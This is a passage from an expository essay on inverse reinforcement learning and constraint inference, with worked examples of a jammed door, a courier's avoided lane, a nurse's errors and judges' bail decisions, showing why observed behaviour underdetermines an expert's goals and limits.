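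Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to tasks with continuous states and actions, such as steering. In these tasks, the expert's behavior determines the reward only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes in states she never visits. In the model, the expert is noisy and occasionally tries every action, so the only states she never visits are those that can't be reached from her starting point. A finite set of demonstrations also leaves out rare states and much else she could have done but didn't.

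They also showed how fast a learner can improve when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the squared error in the learned weights. But their measure of error ignores any combination of weights that behaviour cannot reveal, and more demonstrations do not help to identify those combinations.

### The jammed door

A small example shows when the remaining freedom matters. A woman at Start wants to get to Goal. The action "forward" takes her through a door to Mid for a true reward of 0, and going forward again takes her to Goal for a true reward of 10. A detour takes her straight from Start to Goal for a true reward of 6. There is no discounting.

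Suppose an algorithm learns from her demonstrations a reward of 5 for each forward step and 6 for the detour. This is potential shaping with Φ equal to −5 at Mid and 0 elsewhere. Going forward still earns 10 in total and the detour 6. If her choices are noisy, the log-odds of going forward are 10 − 6 = 4 under either reward, so she goes forward 98.2 per cent of the time. The algorithm could not distinguish the two rewards from any number of demonstrations in this building.

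Then the first door jams, so pushing it leaves her at Start. A planning program that has the jam in its model gets ten steps in which to act. Under the true reward, pushing earns nothing, so the program takes the detour at once, provided there is a small penalty for delay. Under the learned reward, each push earns 5, so the program pushes the jammed door nine times and then takes the detour. This earns 51, compared with 6 for taking the detour at once and 50 for pushing ten times.

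The 5 for the first step is in effect part of the 10 at Goal, given early, and it is correct only while pushing the door leads to Mid. The error comes from storing the reward by state and action without recording where the action led. If the learner applied the shaping formula to each actual move, a push that ended back at Start would earn 0 + Φ(Start) − Φ(Start) = 0, and the program would take the detour. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 proof that shaping in this form preserves the best policies in every environment. But the demonstrations cannot supply the zero for a failed push, because nobody in them pushed the door and stayed at Start.

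Cao and colleagues' theorem also makes it easy to construct other rewards that fit. For any choice of *V*, exactly one reward produces the observed policy. Setting *V* to zero everywhere gives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes each action.

| | True reward | Learned reward | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from Start | 0 | 5 | −0.02 |
| Forward from Mid | 10 | 5 | 0 |
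| Detour from Start | 6 | 6 | −4.02 |
| Chance of going forward, door open | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Best plan, door jammed, ten steps | Detour | Nine pushes, then detour | Ten pushes |

A program that maximises the log-probability reward never takes the detour, since ten pushes reduce its total reward by only about 0.18. This reward contains only the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that fitting rewards of this kind is the same optimisation problem as ordinary imitation. An algorithm can therefore carry out inverse reinforcement learning correctly and still produce a reward function that only copies the expert's habits. Cao and colleagues add that many methods implicitly treat the expert as short-sighted, which amounts to holding *V* constant.

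This weakens one of the main reasons for inferring a reward, which is to predict or produce good behaviour in new conditions. The forecast of how Danes would respond to a lower car tax required their actual preferences. Other preferences might have fitted their behaviour under the old tax equally well but given a different forecast.

### Preference or mistake

All of this assumes that the expert pursues her objective optimally, apart from random slips. The trainee in the neonatal unit turned up the incubator's heat as the infant's temperature fell. An algorithm that assumed she was acting optimally would conclude that she wanted the infant warm and cared little about infection. But the chart is also consistent with the more likely explanation, that she cared a great deal about infection and missed the signs.

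Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) analysed this problem in general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the resulting policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function, so if the planner is unknown, behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

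Three of the pairs that fit are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and acts as she does regardless. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and looks only one action ahead. In the third, she gets a penalty for whatever she does and always picks the worst action available.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, and the absurd pairs contain hardly anything else, so they are about as short as a fitting pair can be. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify her biases. It might have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what she would pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine.

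The claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. They also have a simpler result that is harder to dispute. If the sign of the reward in the correct pair is reversed, and the planner minimises where it used to maximise, the new pair produces the same behaviour and its description is only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a nurse who wants infants to recover and is good at her job from one who wants them to die and is systematically bad at achieving that.

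Watching the nurse in more wards does not help either, because the reversed pair fits her behaviour in all of them. Ruling it out requires an assumption from outside the record. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning a belief about which goals are likely or what counts as a mistake. People evidently share many such assumptions, because they often agree about what others want.

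Psychologists met a related problem much earlier. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960), Paul Hoffman proposed modelling clinicians' judgements with formulas that weighted each piece of information about a patient. Such a formula could predict a clinician's judgements well, but Hoffman warned that this did not show the clinician reasoned that way. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. Hoffman was writing about how clinicians reach judgements rather than what they want, but his caution also applies to learned objectives, since a model can predict an expert's decisions accurately and still be wrong about what the expert wants.

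### Estimating skill and goals together

Several groups have tried to infer the reward and the expert's shortcomings at the same time. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) represents expertise by a single number, the *temperature*, which sets how random the person's choices are. The temperature is near zero for a perfect expert and high for a novice. Given a list of features that might matter to the person, the algorithm finds the combination of feature weights and temperature that best explains her actions. In simulations, its errors were on average about a hundred times smaller than those of methods that started from wrong assumptions about the person's preferences and skill. This is a fairly weak comparison, since wrong assumptions are bound to cause errors.

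The model is also ambiguous, because doubling every weight and the temperature leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. The scale of the rewards must therefore be fixed some other way before the temperature can be interpreted. A single temperature can also describe only random error. The trainee would presumably have made the same mistake with the next infant, so her error was not random. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, repeated mistakes of the same kind lead to wrong inferences when a method assumes that mistakes are random.

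Other methods allow for more specific faults. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives the demonstrator a separate level of reliability for each feature, because someone may focus on one aspect of a task and forget another. After the robot asks the person to attend to a neglected feature, the algorithm treats the new demonstrations as reliable evidence about that feature and weak evidence about the others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes that attention takes effort and that people give a decision only as much attention as it deserves. It uses a person's behaviour in several environments to derive linear inequalities that limit both their preferences and the effort of attention to a range of possible values.

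An expert may also improve during the demonstrations. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied an observer who tries to infer what a beginner wants while she is still learning how to get it. In one model of her progress, her average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero over time. In the other, her behaviour approaches that of the noisy expert described above. They proved guarantees for some inference methods in these settings and showed that no guarantee is possible for others.

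Each of these methods gets its answer by assuming that people make only certain kinds of mistake. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the record cannot confirm it. A developer may still have good grounds for such an assumption, and can reasonably suppose, for example, that a trainee nurse is not trying to harm infants. This alone rules out the reversed explanation.

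It is also hard to tell whether variation in an expert's choices is random or reflects information the observer lacks. Machine-learning researchers usually derive the soft Bellman equations by assuming that the expert chooses somewhat at random. Economists derive the same equations by assuming that she always chooses the best action but sees more than the observer does. Kang proves that, with matching settings, the two versions predict identical records. When a nurse orders a test for only one of two infants who look the same on the chart, she may be inconsistent, or she may have seen mottled skin. The equations fit equally well either way, but a hospital would want to remove an inconsistency and keep a response to mottled skin.

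### What narrows the set

When the noise model is reliable, potential shaping is the main obstacle, and a change of environment can remove it. Cao and colleagues proved that observing behavior under the same reward in two environments is typically enough to determine that reward up to a constant. The actions must have sufficiently different effects in the two environments. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. In the door example, if we watched the woman just once with the door jammed and she took the detour straight away, the learned reward of 5 per push would be very unlikely to be hers.

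Demonstrations in some environments narrow down the possible rewards more than demonstrations in others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same features in different layouts. Teaching in one of them produces a reward that works in both, but teaching only in the other leaves more rewards possible, some of which fail in the first. Even unlimited feedback doesn't fix this, because the layout limits which trade-offs any path can show. A learner that takes part in the task can sometimes create a variety of environments itself. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner moves first, so each of its strategies puts the other player in a different environment. The method also targets something weaker than the exact reward.

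Differences in patience can help distinguish between rewards, just as differences in environment can. Suppose a woman with the same true reward discounts each later step by half. Going forward is now worth 5 to her and the detour 6, so she takes the detour. Under the learned reward, going forward would be worth 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, and she would push the door. Her detour therefore rules out the learned reward, provided the observer knows how impatient she is and is right that she wants the same things as her more patient colleague.

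Deadlines can also help tell the two rewards apart. With one step left, pushing forward earns 0 under the true reward and 5 under the learned one, while the detour earns 6 under both. The noisy expert would push forward about 0.2 per cent of the time under the true reward and 27 per cent under the learned one. For this to work in general, Cao and colleagues require that the reward stays the same throughout the task, the observer knows what the final state is worth, and different actions lead to sufficiently different paths.

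Adding experts in the same environment can also narrow the range of rewards that fit the demonstrations. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward that the demonstrations do not rule out. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on how far her results fall short of the best possible, and a reward stays in the set only if every demonstrator is within her limit under that reward. The set can only shrink as demonstrators are added. Under the right conditions, it can come close to the set that a perfect expert would have given, even if none of the demonstrators is nearly perfect.

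Kim and colleagues give a condition under which a new demonstrator's record is guaranteed to narrow the set of objectives that fit. Suppose earlier demonstrators have covered 50 combinations of state and action, and a new one spends a fifth of her time on other combinations, counting later steps for less. Her record is guaranteed to narrow the set if her declared shortfall is below 0.2 ÷ 50, or 0.004, on a scale where the rewards for all combinations add up to 1. It may still narrow the set if her shortfall is larger.

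The declared limits are the method's weak point, because a limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward and one that is too loose rules out very little. Someone has to judge how badly each person performs before anyone has defined good performance. A reward that is equal everywhere also survives, because everyone performs perfectly under it, so Kim and colleagues need extra rules for choosing from the set. Adding more experts in one environment can't remove potential shaping either. Shaping changes the total for every route from a given start by the same amount, so each person's shortfall stays the same. In the building with the open door, someone who takes the detour falls short by 4 under both the true reward and the learned one.

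Developers can also narrow the set by assuming something about the form of the reward. Economists often assume that they know the reward for one action in every state, called the anchor action. In Kang's example of deciding when to replace a bus engine, the anchor is replacement, because the observer is assumed to know what a new engine costs. Kang shows that one anchor per state is enough to identify all the other rewards, but the anchor rewards have to be correct. Mid has only one action, so that action has to be the anchor. An observer who correctly sets its reward at 10, and the detour's at 6, will recover the true reward of 0 for the first step, but one who sets the reward at Mid to 5 will recover the reward that leads an agent to push the jammed door.

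Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. This rules out many of the alternative rewards that fit the demonstrations, but Cao and colleagues show that the task must also link its states in the right way. For example, in a hospital that alternates strictly between day and night shifts, a learner could add a bonus to every day state and subtract a matching amount from every night state without changing anyone's behaviour. A popular method called adversarial IRL tries to separate the lasting part of a reward from the shaping part automatically. According to Kang, it succeeds only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are suitably linked and covered, and training reaches an exact optimum. Real projects will seldom meet all four conditions.

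The ambiguity grows if the reward may change over time, because each time step has its own free parameters. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) looks for a reward with the fewest changes over time or the fewest features. It gives an exact and reasonably fast algorithm for the first, but only an approximate method for the second. These preferences are sensible when an expert's priorities are steady or few. The paper also notes that researchers have no general agreement on which of the fitting rewards to choose. Two teams with the same recordings can therefore learn different objectives if they use different software.

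### When the ambiguity is harmless

How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. If a system only has to do the same job in the same conditions, any reward that reproduces the expert's policy is good enough. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm's policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's own reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function. Confusing the expert's preferences with her errors is also harmless here, in the sense that the system will make her errors about as often as she does.

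Two other ambiguities are usually harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, though it changes how random a noisy expert would appear. Adding the same constant to every reward makes no difference if the task goes on indefinitely or always lasts the same number of steps. But if the task ends when the system reaches its goal, adding a constant can change which policy is best. In the door example, adding 1 to the true reward at every step would make it worth pushing the jammed door nine times before taking the detour, because each wasted step would add to the total reward.

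Potential shaping can be a serious problem for a system that will work in changed conditions, as the jammed door shows. So can not knowing the rewards in places the expert never went, including any limit her work never tested. If a system is meant to do better than the expert, distinguishing her preferences from her errors matters most. To help the trainee, a hospital would need to know that she was trying to protect the infant and had misread the falling temperature, because a system that took her actions as her preferences would help her turn up the heat.

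Potential shaping is also a problem, even in an unchanged environment, when people read a learned reward to find out what an expert cares about. In the door example, the woman would skip Mid if a single step took her to Goal for the same 10, but someone who read the learned reward would wrongly conclude that she values getting to Mid for its own sake.

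## Goals and limits that never show in behaviour

Suppose a developer adds the term *w* × *f* to the reward function to represent the accounts clerk's refusal to pay companies under sanctions, where *f* is 1 if an action pays a sanctioned company and 0 otherwise. No such company has sent an invoice, so *f* is 0 throughout the record, whether the clerk pays or holds. The term therefore has no effect on the log-odds, and the record fits equally well if *w* is zero, minus a million or plus a million.

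The same thing happens with a goal that the expert always meets. If every payment method in the office leaves a trail for the auditors, the clerk's choices can't show whether she cares about audits. To learn that she does, an algorithm would have to see her turn down an untraceable payment that would have been quicker or cheaper.

### Why an expert might never do something

A courier never drives down the lane behind a school. The school may have banned vans, the lane may have speed bumps that damage parcels, a bollard may block it, or he may have no deliveries there. His route log looks the same in all four cases, but what a system that takes over his job should do depends on the reason. An urgent parcel might justify driving over the speed bumps but not breaking the ban. A cargo bike could get past the bollard. If the courier just had no deliveries there and a new customer then moved in,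 a system that had inferred a ban would wrongly leave that customer off its route.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives a similar example. A general model of cars might allow speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h, because of the speed limit, or 4 m/s², because of its engine. The method treats both limits as *constraints*, meaning states or actions that never occur in valid behaviour. These constraints are enough to predict how this car will behave on this road. But with a more powerful engine, only the speed limit should still apply, and the method cannot identify which constraint that is.

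### Inferring a limit from what is missing

The method can often distinguish a limit from a lack of interest. It starts with a reward function the developer already has, such as a preference for short trips, and a model of the environment without the unknown limits. From these it computes how often a slightly random expert would do each thing. Of the things that no demonstration contains, it picks the one with the highest predicted frequency and adds a constraint against it. It then recomputes the predictions and repeats until another constraint would hardly improve the fit.

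If the model predicts that the courier will use the lane on 30 per cent of trips, the probability that 20 trips would all avoid it by chance is 0.7²⁰, or 0.0008. If it predicts 1 per cent, the probability is 0.99²⁰, or 0.82, so the lane's absence from all 20 trips is hardly evidence of anything.

In the model, ruling out a route divides its probability among the remaining routes in proportion to what they already had. Suppose the courier has four routes:

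| Route | Predicted without limits | Taken in 20 trips | Predicted with the lane ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 50% | 14 | 71.4% |
| School lane | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| Ring road | 19% | 6 | 27.1% |
| Farm track | 1% | 0 | 1.4% |

Ruling out the lane makes the 20 recorded trips about 1,250 times as probable (1 divided by 0.0008). Ruling out the farm track as well would make them only a third more probable, so the algorithm should stop after the lane.

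Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule measures the improvement per trip. For a limit that every demonstration respects, this equals −ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of trips on which the current model expects the expert to break the limit. The lane scores 0.36 and the farm track 0.014, so with the threshold of 0.1 used in their main tests, the algorithm accepts the lane and rejects the farm track. This threshold also excludes any other limit that the model expects the expert to break on fewer than about 9.5 per cent of trips, however many trips are recorded. The chance of the expert avoiding the farm track by luck for 1,000 trips would be about 0.00004, but the track would still score only about 0.01. A rule that took account of the number of trips would detect this limit, though no rule can detect a limit on something that the model never expects the expert to do.

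Short records cause the opposite error. Suppose a city has 200 streets and the model expects each one on 10 per cent of trips. On average, about 24 of them will be missing from 20 trips by chance, and each scores just above the threshold. In their simulations, Scobee and Sastry found more false constraints when they had few demonstrations or set the threshold low. If an algorithm can choose any set of constraints, the best fit always forbids everything the expert was not seen doing. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time. Later methods often penalise larger constraint sets, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

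Scobee and Sastry also tried the method on people. Sixteen volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor, and the researchers divided the floor into squares one foot wide. The reward function came from earlier recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle but didn't mark every square of it, and it added three constraints where nothing stood in the way. In a simulated grid with known limits, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was at the bottom right, so that move would have been rare even without the ban.

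The recordings without the obstacle helped considerably because they showed what people would do if the limit did not exist. A developer who wants to learn a clerk's limits has no recordings of the clerk working without them, and has to assume a reward function instead. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred limits can be badly wrong too. Suppose the courier dislikes narrow streets and would use the lane on only 1 per cent of trips even if it were allowed. A model based only on distance will predict 30 per cent and wrongly infer a ban. The method also requires every demonstration to stay within the limit. If the courier once drove down the lane to let an ambulance pass, the algorithm can no longer infer the ban.

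### Transferring a limit to another task

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm considers states and actions one by one, which is impractical when a robot's position and joint angles vary continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a neural network to give each state and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training alternates between two steps. In the first, a policy learns to earn as much of the known reward as it can while avoiding what the network currently scores as forbidden. The second step lowers the network's scores for what the policy does and the expert does not, with a penalty for forbidding more than necessary.

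In one example, a simulator contains two bridges but omits the lion on the lower one. A policy trained in the simulator takes the shorter route across the lower bridge, while the expert, who knows about the lion, goes the long way round. The algorithm learns from this detour to avoid the lower bridge, without learning that the lion is the reason.

In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for moving away from its starting point, and an invisible limit stopped it from going far backwards. Both the researchers' method and a variant of a well-known imitation method learned to respect the limit. The researchers then applied the learned limits to two other robots, one with a different shape and task and one with two disabled legs. Only the limits from the researchers' method allowed these robots to perform as well as an expert. With the limits from the imitation method, the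 new robots never broke a rule, so counting violations alone would have shown no problem. But they earned less reward than robots given no limits, because the learned limits also ruled out much of what they needed to do.

All this depends on knowing the reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. This ambiguity is in addition to the one caused by potential shaping. Researchers usually handle it by assuming they can observe the reward, then looking for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour the reward doesn't.

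The courier's lane shows how little the data may contribute here. Suppose vans may use the lane, but he treats its speed bumps as a penalty of 5, on a scale where differences in reward are log-odds. He would then take the lane about once in 350 trips, and the chance of seeing no such trip in 20 is 0.94. Under a ban, the chance is 1. The record therefore can't distinguish the ban from the penalty. The two still have different consequences, because a delivery worth an extra 10 would justify taking the lane under the penalty but not under the ban. Preferring the smallest set of constraints doesn't help, since both explanations concern the same lane.

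Varying the tasks helps reveal limits that a single task never tests. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts a method in which each task has its own known reward and one shared constraint has to account for the expert's behaviour in all of them. When a courier has many destinations, more shortcuts would be useful to him, so more of the ones he avoids are evidence of a limit. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) goes further, with an algorithm that chooses the start and end points of the expert's next demonstration so that the most direct route passes through the places where its estimate of the limits is least certain.

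Other work has extended these methods to more settings. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, train policies to respect several types of limit at once. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) covers collision avoidance for a quadcopter and a swimming robot. Its method needs no examples of unsafe behaviour, which is useful because experts seldom supply any. However, a limit that only forbids things nobody would do anyway still has no effect on the behaviour these methods compare.

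### Evidence in the state of the world

A limit may affect the surroundings even if nobody recorded the expert at work. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) notes that people have usually arranged the places where they live and work to suit themselves, and that they easily forget to tell a robot about preferences those places already satisfy. In the paper's example, which AIhub describes, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest path runs through a vase. The robot can predict that it will break the vase, but its reward function doesn't penalize that.

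Shah and Krasheninnikov's group developed an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It searches for preferences that would make the present state likely, given what people could have done before the robot arrived. Suppose Alice has crossed the room 50 times, and someone who didn't care about the vase would have knocked it over on 10 per cent of crossings. If she didn't care, the chance of the vase surviving would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so the intact vase is good evidence that she has been walking around it. If she put it there this morning and has crossed the room only twice, the chance is 0.81 and the robot has learned very little. This is the same calculation as for the courier's lane, except that the robot sees only the result of the trips.

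A house of cards, another of AIhub's examples, is a different kind of evidence. Somebody must have made an effort to build it and probably wouldn't want the robot to knock it down. Similarly, an office supplier file with a tax number checked for every company is evidence that somebody wanted those numbers checked, even if the checking happened before any recording began.

Inferring people's preferences from the state of a room requires a good model of what would have happened if nobody cared. A vase in a corner that no one walks through would survive anyway, so finding it intact is little evidence that anyone protected it. People also live with things they dislike, such as a damp wall they can't afford to repair, and a robot that assumed they had chosen everything around them would try to preserve the damp. The robot also has to guess how long people have been acting on the room and whose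 preferences it reflects, since an office may still follow the filing system of someone who left ten years ago.

In *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (2019), Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that most ways of changing a house would make it worse. The house's present state is therefore a sensible guide to what a robot should leave alone. It is less useful for deciding what the robot should improve, because it doesn't show changes the owner has planned but not yet made.

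### When the learner has no term for the goal

The methods described so far can infer only the goals and limits that their designers allowed for. If they model the reward function as a weighted sum of known features, they wrongly attribute a preference about anything else to something the model does include.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied this with a robot arm that carried cups. A person pushed the arm down to show that the cups should stay close to the table. The robot could locate the table and avoid hitting it, but distance from the table was not among the preferences it could learn. In the nurse example, the mottled skin was missing from the record, but here the robot had the measurement and lacked a term for it in its objective.

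Many algorithms assign a probability to each possible objective instead of choosing one. Bobu and colleagues explain why this isn't enough. Suppose a robot starts with equal probabilities for two objectives, keeping away from a laptop and moving efficiently, and a downward push has a probability of 4 per cent under the first and 2 per cent under the second. After five such pushes, the odds will be 32 to 1 for the laptop objective. The robot gives that objective a high probability even though it explains the pushes very badly, because the only alternative explains them worse.

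Their remedy is to infer a second quantity along with the objective, called situational confidence. It is the inverse of the temperature that Carreno-Medrano and colleagues used to measure expertise, so zero confidence means treating the person's actions as random. If the person could push up, down or sideways or leave the arm alone, random behaviour gives a downward push a probability of 25 per cent, about six times what the laptop explanation gives. Confidence therefore falls, and at low confidence every objective predicts nearly the same thing, so the push barely changes the robot's estimate of the objective. The robot still doesn't learn that the person cares about the table, but its low confidence signals that none of the objectives it is considering explains the push well.

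Low confidence may mean that the person is a novice, or that she is skilfully pursuing something the robot's objective doesn't include. The equations are the same in both cases, so a developer who attributes a low value to clumsiness may discard the best evidence that a feature is missing.

Bobu and colleagues tested the approach on demonstrations of arm movements and in a user study of physical corrections, always with only a few possible features. They acknowledge a difficulty that grows with the number of features. A robot with many features will usually find some combination that explains a push fairly well, and will treat the rest as slight human error. Only a large and varied set of corrections would show that no single combination explains them all. People also correct the robot only when it does something wrong. If its usual path happens to keep the cups low, the person has no reason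 to push, and the gap will go unnoticed until the path changes.

### Objectives that people do not think to list

One response is to ask the experts to list everything that matters before choosing the features. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how complete such lists are. Participants were asked to list every objective relevant to an important decision of their own. They then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of about 30, and marked which of those they had already written down.

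| Decision | People | Listed unaided | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of MBA programme, full-time students | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choice of MBA programme, executive students | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choice of summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In each study, people had left out more than half of the objectives they later ticked. In the first study, 71 per cent of participants left out at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest. The internship students were making the decision at the time, and had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through. They later rated the objectives they had missed almost as highly as those they had listed, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 on a scale from 1 to 9.

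Some people may have ticked objectives that had never influenced them, since ticking a box is easier than thinking of an objective. Bond and colleagues have some evidence that this is not the main explanation. When they added a made-up objective, mentoring other employees, to the internship students' rating task, it scored only 2.9. Participants were also generous in matching their own lists to the master list, and one counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for making good networking contacts. Stricter matching would have made the unaided lists look even shorter. The studies do not show that people who forgot an objective went on to choose badly. The courier may well act on goals he would forget to list, but a reward function built from his list would leave them out.

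A case at the disc-drive maker Seagate suggests that even experienced, motivated people leave out many of their objectives. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each about the aims of a new software company, prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders, and let them revise their lists afterwards. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the executives agreed as a group that it described the company's aims. On average, each of them had named 36 per cent of the list. Three objectives, including being a good corporate citizen, were each named by only one executive, so a thirteenth might well have added something new. However, agreement in a meeting is weaker evidence than objectives ticked in private, because some executives may have accepted colleagues' aims that they did not personally hold.

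*Improving the generation of decision objectives* (2010), a later paper by the same researchers, tested ways to make the lists longer. Category names helped, and so did telling people that they had missed important objectives and challenging them to do better. Sample objectives helped less. A developer could also compile a master list from several experts or from a language model, which has learned many norms that people seldom state. In either case, somebody still has to check which items the demonstrating expert holds and how much each one matters.

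### What the judges may have wanted

An analyst who leaves an objective out can mistake a deliberate choice for an error. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) faces this problem in its study of bail in New York City. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under state law at the time, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from more than 750,000 cases. In their simulations, releasing people in order of predicted risk could cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9 per cent with no more missed appearances.

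They first had to address missing data, since nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could start with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, use the algorithm to choose which of them to jail, and compare the results with those of stricter judges.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues called the second problem *omitted-payoff bias*. Suppose a judge releases a woman with a high risk of missing court because her children would otherwise go into care. This may be a good decision given the judge's aims, even though it is a mistake by the algorithm's measure. The algorithm's apparent improvement would then come partly from ignoring the children. The researchers checked the other aims they could measure and found that an algorithm could reduce every category of crime in the data, including violent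 crime, while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants. These checks make it hard to attribute the whole gain to the judges' concern for safety or racial fairness, but they cannot cover aims the data did not record, such as keeping a family together or protecting someone's job.

Ashesh Rambachan later asked whether any reasonable set of aims could justify the judges' choices. If none can, the judge must be misjudging the risk. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he estimated that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make such mistakes systematically. This is stronger evidence of error than a comparison with one chosen outcome, but it still requires an assumption about which facts about a defendant may properly affect a judge's aims. If the analyst allows every fact to affect them, almost any pattern of release can be explained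 as a preference.

Even with a full list of the expert's aims, designers would still have to choose between learning from the expert's immediate judgements and learning from considered ones. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an algorithm that automates a radiologist's work. It learns to predict the diagnoses she makes in the moment, but the hospital wants the ones she would make on reflection. If she never goes back to an image, the record contains only her initial diagnosis.

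### When goals conflict

A judge deciding whether to release a mother before trial has to weigh the welfare of the children against the risk of a missed court date. The decision shows which mattered more in that case, but not what the judge would do if the risk were twice as high.

The clerk faces smaller versions of this. A supplier she has dealt with for ten years asks for $800 the same day, and she pays before finishing her fraud checks. She may have a rule that payments under $1,000 can skip the checks. She may trust any supplier she has known that long. Or she may weigh the supplier's goodwill against the expected loss, which is $8 if there is a 1 per cent chance of fraud. If the same supplier then asks for $20,000 on the same terms, she would hold the payment under the first rule and make it under the second. Under the third, the expected loss is now $200, and her choice can't be predicted,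 because the earlier payment showed only that goodwill is worth at least $8 to her. Seeing her pay a hundred more $800 invoices would not raise that minimum.

Yuan (2026), in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, argues that experts under similar constraints reach different judgements because they resolve conflicts between their commitments differently, such as conflicts between efficiency and craftsmanship. Yuan proposes that experts develop stable priorities by repeatedly resolving these conflicts, and that a model of the expert should represent those priorities. The paper is conceptual and has no data, so it offers no way yet to measure the priorities or check that they hold in a new conflict.

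Differences between experts also complicate constraint inference, since most methods assume that all the demonstrators want the same thing. If one clerk puts suppliers first and another puts fraud checks first, an algorithm that pools their records will infer a compromise that neither holds. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the limits that all the experts share and each expert's own preferences. A developer could use such a method to separate an office rule from one clerk's habits, provided that the clerks' work included cases where the rule affected what they did. Neither clerk's record would cover the $20,000 request, however, and the two might well disagree about it.

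## Rare events and recovery from mistakes

Suppose each batch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing the accounts clerk's payment system halfway through. A record of 20,000 batches will contain two crashes on average, but it has a 13.5 per cent chance of containing none and a 27 per cent chance of containing only one. A developer would need about 30,000 batches to be 95 per cent sure of recording at least one crash.

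A crash or two would show what the clerk did, but not how she weighs her options. After a crash she can send the whole batch again and risk paying some suppliers twice, or wait for the bank and risk paying them late. If the record had two crashes and she sent the batch again both times, this would only show, at 95 per cent confidence, that she does so in more than about 22 per cent of crashes, so she might still prefer to wait. If she sent the batch again in 80 crashes out of 100, the log-odds would be 1.4, give or take 0.5, which is a usable estimate. But recording 100 crashes would take about a million batches. The crashes would also have to be alike, and a crash on a quiet Tuesday presents a different problem from one just before a holiday with the payroll in the batch.

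A high rate of agreement can hide the gap, as with the nurse's blood tests. A policy that gets only the two crashes wrong still matches the clerk in 99.99 per cent of batches.

### Good experts seldom show how to recover

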